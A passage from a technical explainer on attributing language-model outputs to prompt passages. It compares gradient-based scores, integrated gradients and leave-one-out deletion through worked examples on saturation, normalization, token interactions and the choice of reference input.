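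These scores came from ablation, not gradients, so the factor 1 − p is not the only problem. Once the reasoning states the answer, the model can copy it from there, so if someone explains only the final answer and holds the reasoning fixed, deleting the passage that supplied the fact may also have little effect. Log-odds would enlarge the scores, but much of the answer would still be attributed to the reasoning.

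If the response being attributed includes the reasoning, the attribution also covers the tokens where the model first used the passage. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* argues that a plain sum over generated tokens is still incomplete, because it counts the prompt's direct influence on each token but omits influence that reaches a later token through an earlier one.

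### When attention has already settled

In an attention head, each position in the text copies information from other positions. The head scores each position it could copy from by matching the copying position's query vector with that position's key vector. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then multiplies each position's value vector, which holds the content to be copied, by its weight and adds up the results.

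*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that if only one position's score varies, its weight a follows the S-shaped curve that links log-odds to probability. The slope of that curve is a(1 − a). Suppose a token in a passage has a score of 6 and its only competitor has a score of 0. The token's weight is then 0.9975, and the slope is about 0.0025. Lowering its score to 0 would cut the weight to 0.5, a change of almost 0.5, but extrapolating from the slope gives a change of only 0.015.

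That affects only one of the two ways in which a passage acts on a head. The gradient with respect to the value vector is multiplied by the weight itself, 0.9975, so it is barely reduced. Suppose that copying the passage's token in full adds 3 to the answer's log-odds, and copying the competitor in full adds −1. Deleting the passage leaves only the competitor and lowers the log-odds by 3.99. If the passage's score and value both shrink in proportion to its presence weight, the gradient estimate is a fall of 3.05, nearly all of it through the value. This is about a quarter too low, which is tolerable.

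The gradient underestimates a passage's effect much more when the passage only directs attention. Suppose an instruction such as "use the figures in the second table" supplies no content but raises the right token's attention score from −2 to 6. Removing the instruction would lower the log-odds by 3.5, but the gradient estimate is a fall of 0.08.

Kramár and colleagues found this pattern among the internal components of Pythia-12B. They used gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each component's activity with its activity on a different prompt, then made the replacements to check the estimates. Many of the components that the gradient had ranked far too low were queries and keys, and many of those changed the attention weights greatly when replaced. These misses became much rarer when the researchers recomputed the softmax exactly and used gradients only for the rest of the network.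 Doing this for all queries and keys together took less computation than two forward passes.

With several competing positions, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the gradient with respect to a score in a more general form. If uⱼ is the score of position j, aⱼ its weight, and hⱼ the sensitivity of the output to that weight, then

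$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_j} = a_j \sum_{k \neq j} a_k (h_j - h_k)$$

When aⱼ is close to 1, all the other weights are close to 0, and so is the sum. The sum is also small when the other positions with large weights hold similar content, which is a form of redundancy.

### Layers that cancel out scale

Transformers repeatedly rescale their internal vectors to a standard size. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. A newer variant, RMS normalization, skips the subtraction. With either method, doubling the input vector leaves the output almost unchanged.

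If scaling the input has no effect, the derivative in the direction of the input is 0. That derivative is the dot product of the gradient and the input, so gradient times input sums to 0. In LayerNorm, the sum is not exactly 0 because the layer adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed in *XAI for Transformers* that the total gradient times input before the layer equals the total after it multiplied by ε/(ε + variance). With a variance of 1 and ε at 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 remains.

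Passage scores can total 0 even when the individual scores are not 0. Suppose the input to a layer is the vector (3, 4), where passage A supplied the 3 and passage B the 4. The layer divides the vector by its length, 5, to give (0.6, 0.8), and the model uses only the first coordinate. Deleting A lowers that coordinate from 0.6 to 0, while deleting B raises it to 1 because the vector's length falls from 5 to 3.

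| Score | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion effect | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gradient times input | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, divisor held constant | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

Ordinary gradient times input underestimates A because the two scores must sum to zero. The last row uses Ali and colleagues' remedy of treating the divisor as a constant during the backward pass. This gives A's exact effect but misses B's entirely, because B acts only by changing the divisor.

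The gradient itself is (0.128, −0.096) here, with an L2 norm of 0.16, so the norm still shows that the input matters. This may partly explain why Bastings and colleagues found the norm much better than gradient times input on BERT, which uses LayerNorm throughout, but worse on an LSTM, which doesn't use LayerNorm in its standard form.

Shrinking a passage's embeddings also fades the passage unevenly, because Llama and Qwen models normalize each embedding before the first attention layer. If an embedding's coordinates have a mean square of 1 and ε is 0.00001, shrinking the embedding to 1% of its size leaves the normalized vector at about 95% of its full length. The input to that layer therefore stays almost unchanged until the embeddings have nearly vanished. Shrinking can still affect later layers, because residual connections carry the unnormalized embedding past the first layer. But the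 slope at full size is a poor guide to the drop near zero.

Ali and colleagues tested their remedy by starting with a text of placeholder tokens and restoring the real ones, highest score first. With a better ranking, the probability of the correct prediction rises sooner, so the area under its curve is larger. On a set of short film reviews, holding the LayerNorm divisor constant raised the area from 0.847 to 0.907. Holding the attention weights constant instead raised it only to 0.855, and doing both gave 0.908. Holding the divisor alone constant improved the result on all nine of their datasets, which included images and molecules as well as text.

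The evidence from newer language models is mixed. Edin and colleagues combined a constant divisor with two other changes to the gradient, then removed each change in turn. They measured how far the prediction fell when they deleted the highest-scoring tokens. For the smallest Llama model, letting the divisor vary again gave worse results on all six datasets, and on one of them the score fell from 0.69 to 0.36. For Qwen-2.5-3B, it gave equal or better results on all six. Holding the divisor constant takes little compute and is worth trying, but it can also discard a real effect, as it does for passage B.

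### Slopes between two runs

Each of these repairs deals with one kind of flat region. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, replace the slopes throughout the network. They run the prompt once as it is and once with all the tokens under study replaced by end-of-sequence tokens. At each operation with one input, they then use the slope of the straight line between the two results:

$$\frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

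where a is the operation's input, h is its output, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the real and the masked prompt. For the function at the start of this section, the slope is (1 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 0.5. Multiplied by the change of 2 in x, it gives the full effect of 1. For the passage that raises the log-odds from −2 to 8, the slope of the log-probability is 0.213 instead of 0.0003, and the estimate is exactly 2.13.

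Operations with several inputs need extra rules. When attention weights and values both change, Liang and colleagues average each over the two runs. They derive separate formulas for softmax and RMS normalization. A modified backward pass then propagates the slopes to the embeddings. The resulting token scores add up to the measured difference between the two runs, so one can sum them over a passage.

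DeltaTrace ranked tokens well in most of the paper's tests, which masked tokens in order of score and measured how quickly the response lost probability. It had the best average on 10 of 13 tasks with Qwen3-8B. The comparison did not include plain gradient times input or integrated gradients.

Sundararajan and colleagues had objected that the slopes used by earlier methods of this type don't generally follow the chain rule, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways can give different scores. IG avoids this because it uses ordinary gradients. It also handles saturation better than gradient times input does, and *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) confirmed this on networks with adjustable saturation.

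When DeltaTrace masks several passages together, its scores add up to the passages' joint effect, as IG scores do. They therefore do not reproduce leave-one-out scores, even with every slope corrected.

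## Interactions between tokens and between passages

In the meeting example, deleting passage A has little effect while B is in the prompt and a large effect once B is gone. A Taylor series shows that such interactions between passages need not make gradient scores differ from deletion effects, whereas interactions among the words of a single passage usually do.

### A series in one passage's weight

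As before, Lᵢ(t) is the response's log-probability when passage i has presence weight t and the rest of the prompt stays as it is. Expanding Lᵢ around t = 1 and then setting t to 0 gives

$$D_i = L_i'(1) - \frac{1}{2} L_i''(1) + \frac{1}{6} L_i'''(1) - \cdots$$

provided that the series converges and that a weight of 0 has the same effect as deletion. The first term is the gradient score, and the remaining terms are what it misses. The error also has an exact form without an infinite series:

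$$L_i'(1) - D_i = \int_0^1 t\, L_i''(t)\, dt$$

The error is the total curvature (second derivative) between absence and full presence, with more weight on the part near full presence. The gradient score is too low if the log-probability levels off as the passage is scaled up, because the curvature is then negative, and too high if the log-probability rises faster and faster.

Every derivative here is with respect to passage i's own weight. Liaw and colleagues instead expand the log-probability in the weights of all passages at once. For their prompt of twelve news items, the fourth-order part of the expansion has 12⁴ = 20,736 coefficients, one for each ordered choice of four items with repeats allowed. The effect of deleting the seventh item depends on only one of these, the coefficient for choosing that item four times. Coefficients that mix different items do not contribute, because only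 one weight changes.

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) derives the corresponding result for single inputs and groups of inputs. Gradient times input is the first-order term of the Taylor expansion. The effect of deleting one input also includes that input's own higher-order terms. The effect of deleting a group, such as the tokens in a passage, further includes the interactions among its members.

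### When the output is linear in each weight

If the log-probability is linear in each passage's weight when the other weights are fixed, then all the higher derivatives in the series are zero and the gradient score equals the deletion effect exactly.

This holds however strongly the passages interact. For example, if L = −4 + 3abc, where a, b and c are the weights of three passages, the response depends on having all three. The slope in a is 3bc, which is 3 in the full prompt. Deleting the first passage lowers L from −1 to −4, also a difference of 3.

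Mathematicians call such a function multilinear. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) points out that exactly one multilinear polynomial matches the outputs for every subset of the inputs. Ablation results alone therefore never imply that the gradient is wrong, however strongly the passages interact. The error depends on how the model responds to passages that are partly present.

*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how Guillermo Owen constructed this polynomial. Include each passage in the prompt with a probability equal to its weight, independently of the others, and average the output over all the prompts that could result. If v(K) is the log-probability when the prompt contains only the passages in the set K, the average is

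$$f(t_1, \ldots, t_n) = \sum_K v(K) \prod_{j \in K} t_j \prod_{j \notin K} (1 - t_j)$$

If the weight tᵢ were the probability that passage i is present, the slope of the expected output in tᵢ when all weights are 1 would be exactly the deletion effect of passage i, and the two methods would always agree. But computing that slope requires running the model without the passage, which is the work the gradient is meant to avoid. An ordinary backward pass instead gives the slope for shrinking embeddings or weakening attention, and a network's output is generally not linear in those.

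### Two units in one passage or in two

All the tokens in a passage fade together, so their interactions contribute to the error again. The smallest case has two units, u and v, which can be tokens or whole passages. Each equals 1 when present and 0 when absent.

If the output is uv, both units are needed. *TracLLM* (2025), a method for tracing responses to long contexts, includes an example in which two texts support "Alice is taller than Charlie" only together, as they would if one compared Alice with Bob and the other compared Bob with Charlie. If the output is u + v − uv, either unit is enough, as with two reminders of the same meeting.

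| Where u and v are | Score | Both needed: uv | Either suffices: u + v − uv |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passage | Summed gradient times input | 2 | 0 |
| One passage | Deletion effect | 1 | 1 |
| One passage | Integrated gradients (IG) | 1 | 1 |
| Separate passages | Gradient times input | 1 each | 0 each |
| Separate passages | Deletion effect | 1 each | 0 each |
| Separate passages | Integrated gradients (IG) | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |

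When the units share a passage, they share a weight t, and the output uv becomes t², which has a slope of 2 at t = 1. Each unit's gradient holds the other unit at 1, so each unit gets credit for the whole output and the sum counts that output twice. Deleting the passage lowers the output from 1 to 0, an effect of 1.

If either unit suffices, the output becomes 2t − t², whose slope at t = 1 is 0. A small change to one unit has no effect while the other is present, so both units' gradients are 0 and so is their sum. But deletion removes both units, so the output again falls from 1 to 0. The second derivatives of the two functions are 2 and −2, so subtracting half of each turns the gradient scores of 2 and 0 into the correct value of 1.

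IG starts from a reference input in which both units are absent and averages the slope over the whole fade. Both 2t and 2 − 2t average 1 between t = 0 and t = 1.

When u and v are in separate passages, u can fall from 1 to 0 while v stays at 1. The product uv then equals u, so its slope is 1 and deleting u lowers the output by 1. The function u + v − uv stays at 1, so its slope and the deletion effect are both 0. The gradient gives the deletion effect exactly in both cases because both functions are linear in u.

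IG scales both passages together even when it scores them separately. When both weights equal α, the slope of uv with respect to u is α, which averages 0.5 as α goes from 0 to 1. The slope of u + v − uv with respect to u is 1 − α, which also averages 0.5.

### Longer combinations inside a passage

With k tokens, the errors can be much larger. If all k tokens are needed, the output is tᵏ, so the summed gradient is k, while the deletion effect is 1. If any one of them is enough, the summed gradient is 0, but the deletion effect is still 1. A second-order correction doesn't always improve the estimate. For ten tokens that are all needed, it changes the estimate from 10 to −35, even though the full series adds up to 1.

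Negation is a common form of interaction between tokens. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress", which a sentiment classifier rates as positive. Masking "never" makes the rating negative. Suppose that "never" and "fails" contribute +1 to the rating when both are present, −1 when only one is, and 0 when neither is (these numbers are invented). Removing either word lowers the rating by 2, so the two word scores add up to 4, but removing both words lowers it by only 1.

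For a real passage S faded by shrinking its embeddings, the chain rule gives the curvature at full presence as

$$L_S''(1) = \sum_{j \in S} \sum_{k \in S} x_j^\top H_{jk}\, x_k$$

where Hⱼₖ contains the second derivatives with respect to the embeddings of tokens j and k. The terms with j = k are each token's own curvature, and all the others are interactions between two tokens of the passage.

A second-order method has to include those pairs to correct a passage score. Pramanik and colleagues present HETA's second derivatives as a way to capture interactions, but the curvature score they compute for a token uses only that token's own block, Hⱼⱼ. In both functions in the table, each unit's own second derivative is zero and all the curvature comes from the pair, so summing these scores would miss it. HETA also masks tokens one at a time, which misses repetition too because the other copy remains.

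### Integrated gradients share out credit

Because of completeness, the IG scores of the two passages in the table must add up to 1 in each case. Their deletion effects add up to 2 if both passages are needed and to 0 if either suffices, so the two methods cannot match even when the integral is exact.

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) derives how integrated gradients (IG) divides an interaction among its inputs. With a reference input of zero, IG divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. It therefore splits uv equally between u and v, but gives two thirds of u²v to u and one third to v. When each unit is either present (1) or absent (0), uv and u²v are equal, so no ablation could distinguish them. Deleting either unit lowers both functions by 1.

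Lundstrom and Razaviyayn regard this sensitivity to exponents as a strength. For the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with both inputs equal to 2, IG assigns 100/101 of the output to x₁. They find this fairer than the Shapley value's even split. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages the effect of adding an input over every order in which the inputs could be added. For passages in a prompt, basing credit on the exponents is harder to defend, since they depend on the chosen method of fading a passage.

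*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) identifies IG with the Aumann–Shapley rule, which economists use to divide a shared cost. The connection to leave-one-out is clearest for Owen's polynomial. If all its weights rise together from 0 to 1, the average slope in tᵢ is the Shapley value of passage i, and the slope at 1 is the passage's deletion effect. IG applied to those weights would therefore give the exact Shapley value.

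*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with an image classifier that recognizes a study room. The classifier's output is 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each object is 1 if present and 0 if absent.

| Score | Book | Desk | Lamp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion effect | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
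| Gradient times input | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 |

The output for the full image is 5. Deletion assigns the entire interaction, worth 2, to each of the three objects. Deng and colleagues count this as a fault because they require the scores to include each interaction exactly once in total. That requirement is sensible for dividing up a total, but removing the lamp does lower the output by 2, and IG's score of 0.67 would be a poor prediction of that drop.

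The two papers by Deng and colleagues describe single-input deletion differently because they start the Taylor series from different inputs. The 2021 paper, which lists deletion among the methods that leave out interactions, starts from the full input. In that series, as in the one for Dᵢ above, the lamp's deletion effect contains only derivatives with respect to the lamp. The 2023 paper, which finds that deletion gives each interaction in full to every member, starts from the empty input. There the same 2 appears as part of a product of three objects.

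Sharing credit between passages that repeat each other can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a third passage contributes 0.4 on its own. Deleting it changes the output by 0.4, while deleting either of the other two changes nothing, so leave-one-out ranks it first. IG ranks it last because it assigns 0.4 to this passage and 0.5 to each of the others. Ordinary gradients match leave-one-out here because the function is linear in each weight, so a single backward pass predicts the deletion effects better than IG, even when the IG integral is computed exactly.

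Running integrated gradients (IG) separately for each passage, interpolating only that passage between the baseline and the input, would avoid sharing interaction effects between passages. But this has little practical use because deleting the passage takes less computation.

### The two reminders

The probabilities given earlier for the meeting example are enough to work out all three scores, if one assumes that the log-probability is linear in each passage's weight. Let a and b be the weights of passages A and B, and keep C in the prompt. The only multilinear function that matches the four log-probabilities is

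$$L(a, b) = -1.609 + 1.526\,a + 1.504\,b - 1.472\,ab$$

The coefficient of ab is negative because A and B repeat each other. Either passage adds about 1.5 by itself, but adding the other after it adds almost nothing. The last column below treats A and B as one passage, as if they were two lines of the same email.

| Score | A | B | A and B as one passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.054 | 0.032 | 0.086 |
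| Deletion effect | 0.054 | 0.032 | 1.558 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.790 | 0.768 | 1.558 |

When A and B are separate passages, the gradient is exact, and IG gives each passage about half of the joint effect. When they form a single passage, IG is exact, and the gradient is too low by a factor of 18. The two cases differ only in how the same prompt is divided into passages for the same model.

In a real model, the log-probability would also be nonlinear in A's own weight, for instance because of saturation. This nonlinearity caused the error in the earlier calculation, which predicted that fading A would lower the log-probability by 0.2 instead of 1.526. Repetition between the passages could not have caused it, because B had already been removed. Whether A should score near zero is a separate dispute about leave-one-out.

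### Larger passages and longer prompts

The gap between gradients and deletion effects may grow with the size of the passages. Part of the case for this is a derivation. When one merges two passages, their summed gradient scores simply add up, but their deletion effects do not:

$$D_{A \cup B} = D_A + D_B - I_{AB}$$

Here I_AB is the interaction between the two passages, which is −1.472 for the reminders. Merging the two passages turns this interaction into an additional error in the gradient score. The gap can still shrink if the new error cancels an old one. The number of token pairs that could interact also rises quickly with length, from 190 in a 20-token sentence to 79,800 in a 400-token document, though most of these pairs may have no noticeable effect.

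A single attention head gives a more definite result. In the scheme that Liaw and colleagues use to fade a passage, the presence weight multiplies the passage's unnormalized attention, and the head then rescales all its attention weights to add up to 1. Suppose the passage receives a share w of the head's attention. If the attention scores and the copied content otherwise stay fixed, working through the formula gives

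$$\text{change in the head's output on deletion} = \frac{\text{slope at full presence}}{1 - w}$$

If a passage has 50 tokens that each receive 1% of a head's attention, the slope for any one token and the effect of deleting it differ by about 1%. The whole passage receives 50% of the attention, so deleting it changes the head's output by twice the sum of the slopes. The tokens interact even if their meanings are unrelated, because the head's attention weights must sum to 1.

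By the same formula, a longer prompt can bring the slope closer to the deletion effect, because unrelated text that draws some of the attention reduces w. *TICDA* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that make predictions from a table of examples in their context. It approximates such a model by a linear predictor fitted to fixed representations of the examples. The main part of an example's deletion effect is then its first-order score divided by 1 − h, where h is its leverage, a measure of how strongly the fit depends on that example. For n examples with d dimensions, average leverage is below d/n. With 1,000 examples and 10 dimensions, it is under 0.01, so the correction is typically about 1%. With fewer examples than dimensions, leverage approaches 1 and the first-order score becomes unreliable. A prompt in which one sentence holds the answer may be closer to this case, even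 if it is long.

Longer prompts widen the gap between integrated gradients (IG) and leave-one-out if they bring in more passages that interact. When k passages repeat one fact and any one of them suffices, IG gives each passage 1/k and deletion gives each 0. When all k are needed, IG still gives each 1/k, but deletion gives each 1. Long prompts can also indirectly widen the gap between plain gradients and leave-one-out, because people often score whole documents instead of sentences to limit the number of scores.

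Kang and colleagues masked random subsets of an input, recorded how the model's output changed, and fitted formulas to predict the output from the mask. On large inputs, formulas that included interactions between parts predicted the output up to 20% better than additive formulas, which give each part a single score. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found average gains of about 15% to 25% with a more efficient method. One of their tests used Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences of context. Formulas with interactions continued to improve as the number of masks grew, after additive formulas had stopped improving.

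These results show that interactions matter in long inputs, but neither study computed gradients. A uniformly random mask removes about half of the input, whereas leave-one-out removes one passage from an otherwise complete prompt. If each sentence is its own passage, interactions between sentences need not make the gradient a less accurate estimate of the leave-one-out effect.

The disagreement between summed saliency and ablation depends on how many interactions fall inside a passage. HotpotQA questions combine facts from different documents, so their strongest interactions probably cross paragraph boundaries. The result could be very different for a contract treated as one passage, if one clause defines a term and another uses it.

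## Choosing what stands in for a missing passage

Integrated gradients (IG) compares the real prompt with a reference input, so its scores depend on what the user chooses to represent missing input. A black picture is a common choice for images, but text has no obvious equivalent. A vector of zeros is still a point in embedding space, and Enguehard (2023) points out in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* that it could lie close to a word with a specific meaning.

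The choice of reference can reverse the sign of a token's score, even when the model is linear. Suppose the output is L = x₁ − x₂ and a token's embedding is (2, 1), so L is 1. Replacing the embedding with the reference (0, 0) lowers L to 0, so the token scores +1. Replacing it with (3, 1) raises L to 2, so the token scores −1. Both scores are correct because each measures the effect of a different replacement.

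### Candidates for an empty token

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended zero embeddings for text. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) used the embedding of the padding token, which software adds to short texts to make all texts in a batch equally long. DeltaTrace, which replaces slopes with differences between two runs, uses end-of-sequence tokens. Enguehard preferred the mask token, which replaces hidden words while a model such as BERT learns to predict them.

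An average can also stand in for the missing passage. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) used the average value of each feature as a reference input for tables of numbers. The counterpart for text would be the mean of all the embeddings in the vocabulary.

| Reference input | What a token's replacement effect measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
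| Zero vector | Shrinking the embedding to nothing | Normalization layers can react abruptly near zero |
| Padding | Putting filler in the token's place | Models normally ignore padding, so its embedding may be untrained |
| End-of-text | Putting a document boundary there | The boundary has a meaning of its own |
| Mask | Knowing which word is there, rather than only that there is one | Most chat models have no trained mask token |
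| Average embedding | Whatever sets the token apart from a typical one | The average is not a word and need not be neutral |

End-of-text tokens could badly distort passage scores because they mark a document boundary. In the meeting prompt, passage A comes before passage B. If end-of-text tokens replace B, the model may treat A as part of an earlier, unrelated document and use it less. B's score would then include some of A's effect and could rise from 0.032 toward the joint effect of 1.558.

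### Why a mask may be better

Enguehard compared padding and mask embeddings on three BERT-type models and three sets of film reviews. One of the tests deletes the 20% of words with the highest scores and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. IG did better with the mask in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For DistilBERT on long reviews from IMDB, the average drop was 0.53 with the mask and 0.19 with padding.

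Enguehard's explanation is that training never shapes the padding embedding, so it could be near some words and far from others. The mask embedding replaces every kind of word during training, so it should not be especially close to any of them.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the effect of removing a token is meaningful only if the model has learned to handle inputs with that token missing. Otherwise, the change in output partly reflects how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar inputs.

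Their own model, Steerling-8B, meets this requirement by design. It is a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked positions a block at a time. Training hides a random share of the tokens and has the model recover them, so it learns to treat a mask as a position with no information. The share is set separately for each block, so the training data includes nearly blank blocks next to nearly intact ones, much like a text with one passage masked. BERT's training hides only about 15% of the tokens, scattered through the text, so it includes nothing like a fully masked paragraph.

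Autoregressive models, which include most chat models, learn to predict the next token from an intact prefix. This training doesn't teach them to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information. Madsen and colleagues note that earlier work created a usable mask by finetuning a model on masked inputs. If an existing chat model were finetuned this way, however, the scores would explain the finetuned model rather than the original.

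The argument for the mask is sound for the two ends of the path, but not for the points between them. Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path from mask to token as made up of states the model was trained on, but they interpolate between the two embeddings in a straight line, and the mixtures along the way never occurred in training. Their four interpretability metrics concern the model's internal concepts, so they don't measure how well these input scores predict anything.

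### Points between words

Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradients at points between the reference input and the real one, and these mixtures are a problem with every reference input. For example, the point halfway between the padding embedding and the embedding of "Thursday" doesn't correspond to any text. The network can still compute a gradient there, but it wasn't trained on such inputs, and IG gives that gradient as much weight as the one at the real word.

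Sanyal and Ren measured the problem by the average distance from each point on the path to the nearest word in the vocabulary. Their remedy, discretized integrated gradients, replaces the straight line with a series of hops:

1. Starting from the real word, pick an anchor word among its nearest neighbors in embedding space.
2. Adjust any coordinate of the anchor that would take the path in the wrong direction, so that every coordinate moves steadily toward the reference.
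3. Use the adjusted vector as the next point on the path, and repeat from the anchor word.

Because of the adjustment, the points are near words but not on them. For DistilBERT on short film reviews, the average distance fell from 0.344 to 0.227.

The integral of the gradient along any path is L at one end minus L at the other, so all paths between the same two ends have the same total. Changing the path only moves credit between tokens. With widely spaced points, though, the computed total can be wrong. Adding more hops made the error larger because the path also became longer. Sanyal and Ren reduced the error from 4.9% to 1.9% by repeatedly inserting midpoints between neighboring points. Those midpoints again lie on straight lines, so an accurate total still depends on gradients at points that don't correspond to any word.

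Sanyal and Ren found that, with padding as the reference, their method did better than IG and other gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The careful choice of neighbors explains only part of this advantage. When they picked anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, they still got about 90% of the improvement over IG on IMDB reviews and 65% on Rotten Tomatoes reviews.

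Enguehard's results suggest that the reference matters more than the path. In the test that deletes the top-scoring words, discretized IG beat ordinary IG in all nine combinations when both used padding as the reference, but lost in all nine when both used the mask. Enguehard takes this as evidence against the idea that the gaps between words are a major problem. It is good evidence for BERT-type sentiment classifiers, which have a trained mask, but the padding results may be more relevant to a chat model without one.

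In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) designed another nonlinear path that stays close to real words. They reported better results than existing methods on almost all their measures for sentiment classification and question answering.

### Fading one passage and keeping the rest

Enguehard objected to the usual path in integrated gradients because it fades all the words at once, so a half-faded sentence can have a different meaning from the original, or no meaning at all. Sequential integrated gradients instead fades each word toward the mask separately, keeping every other word unchanged.

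The same idea works for a passage, and it produces an exact result. Let S be the passage's token positions. Choose a reference input that has replacement embeddings rⱼ at the positions in S and matches the real prompt everywhere else. Tokens outside S score 0, because the difference between their real and reference embeddings is 0. If gⱼ(α) is the gradient at token j when the passage is a fraction α of the way from the replacement to the real text, completeness gives

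$$\sum_{j \in S} \mathrm{IG}_j = \int_0^1 \sum_{j \in S} (x_j - r_j) \cdot g_j(\alpha)\, d\alpha = L(x) - L(x \text{ with } S \text{ replaced by } r)$$

The sum exactly equals the effect of replacing the passage, even when the output is saturated or the tokens interact strongly. The formula that Ancona and colleagues derived for zeroing an input is the case where every rⱼ is 0.

But the right-hand side can be computed without gradients. Once L(x) is known, one forward pass with the passage replaced gives the same number. For ten passages and 50 points on each path, IG takes 500 forward passes and 500 backward passes, while direct replacement takes 11 forward passes.

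This also applies to Enguehard's experiments, where scoring 2,000 IMDB reviews with sequential IG took about five days each for BERT and RoBERTa on one graphics card. Masking each word in turn would have produced the same ranking, apart from errors in approximating the integral, in a small fraction of the time. The paper did not compare sequential IG with this method. With the mask as the reference, sequential IG beat ordinary IG in seven of the nine combinations in the deletion test. Because sequential IG's scores are replacement effects, this result supports replacing one word at a time.

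Gradients are useful for dividing credit within a passage. If a forward pass shows that replacing a ten-page contract lowers the log-probability by 3, a single run of IG splits that 3 among the clauses. Replacing the clauses one by one would not do this if some repeat each other, as the two meeting reminders do. The total depends only on the reference, but the shares also depend on the path.

### Replacing is not deleting

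An exact replacement effect can still differ from the deletion effect. If Rᵢ is the effect of replacing passage i, then

$$D_i = R_i + \big[L(\text{passage replaced}) - L(\text{passage deleted})\big]$$

Suppose that replacing passage A with mask tokens lowers the probability of "Thursday." from 0.95 to 0.93, while deleting A lowers it to 0.90. The replacement effect is then 0.021 and the deletion effect is 0.054, so more than half of the deletion effect comes from the difference between a masked passage and no passage.

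Part of that difference comes from attention, because replacement tokens still receive some of it. Suppose an attention head gives one useful token a score of 3 and every other token a score of 0. If the prompt also contains 50 replacement tokens and 20 other tokens, the useful token receives e³/(e³ + 70), or 22%, of the attention. Deleting the 50 replacement tokens raises its share to e³/(e³ + 20), or 50%.

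Deleting a passage also moves everything after it to an earlier position. In Llama and Qwen models, attention depends on the distance between tokens. Deleting a 400-token document that sits between a fact and the question about it brings the two 400 tokens closer together. Replacing the document's embeddings can't do this, because the number of positions stays the same.

Fading a passage by scaling down the attention to it, as Liaw and colleagues do, solves the first problem, because at a weight of 0 the passage receives no attention. But it leaves a gap in the position numbering. Matching deletion would also require renumbering the later positions, and doing that gradually would need a rule for fractional distances. It is simpler to run the prompt once with the passage replaced and once with it deleted, and see whether the difference is large enough to matter.

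### A test's filler can pick the winner

Researchers also have to choose a replacement when they evaluate attribution methods. The deletion test, a common evaluation for images, replaces pixels from the highest score to the lowest and tracks the model's output for the predicted class. The faster the output falls, the better the method is rated. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) shows that the choice of what replaces the pixels affects which method ranks best.

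One study compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs. The fillers for removed parts of an image included black, the average color, random noise, blurred or shuffled patches, and images with some of their frequencies removed. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the filler, and rankings were similarly unstable on a second classifier with a different architecture.

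The instability occurs even in a linear model with weights wᵢ, where setting input xᵢ to 0 lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ. The best order for the deletion test is therefore the order of wᵢxᵢ. Gradient times input, IG with a zero reference, and zeroing one input at a time all give this ranking. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to an input, the output changes by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever the value of xᵢ. The best order then depends only on the weights, as does a ranking by the plain gradient.

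Picard and colleagues say that the largest weights should come first in the noise test. With their definitions the sign is wrong, because adding positive noise to an input with a positive weight raises the output. Their order would be best if the test subtracted the noise. The main conclusion still holds, since the best order doesn't depend on the inputs' values in either case.

The reversal can be large. In the investment example given earlier, setting an investment to zero lowers the predicted capital by $105,000 for the first and $10,000 for the second, so the first matters more. Subtracting a random amount of up to one dollar instead lowers it by an average of about 53 cents for the first and $5 for the second, so the second matters more.

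Something similar probably affected one of Enguehard's tests, which replaces the top-scoring words with a filler instead of deleting them and measures the change in the log-probability of the predicted class. Gradient times input has no reference input, so switching from padding to the mask should not change its results. For BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, however, its average went from −0.81 to −0.44, where a more negative number is better. In the test that deletes words, it stayed at 0.14. The test's filler probably changed along with the reference, so the deletion results are safer to compare.

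Picard and colleagues looked for a filler that removes information while keeping the image similar to the training data, but no standard filler did both. Fillers that removed more information also made the images less like the training data, and for most fillers, the classifier assigned an object label with high confidence to an image made entirely of filler. Insertion tests, which start from such an image and restore the highest-scoring pixels first, gave more consistent rankings. But about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, so this consistency doesn't show that the rankings are accurate.

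The drawback of a realistic filler is that it can restore the evidence the ablation was meant to remove. If a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, software that fills in the missing background plausibly will paint in more snow. Similarly, a language model asked to write a plausible substitute for passage B might well write another reminder that the budget meeting is on Thursday.

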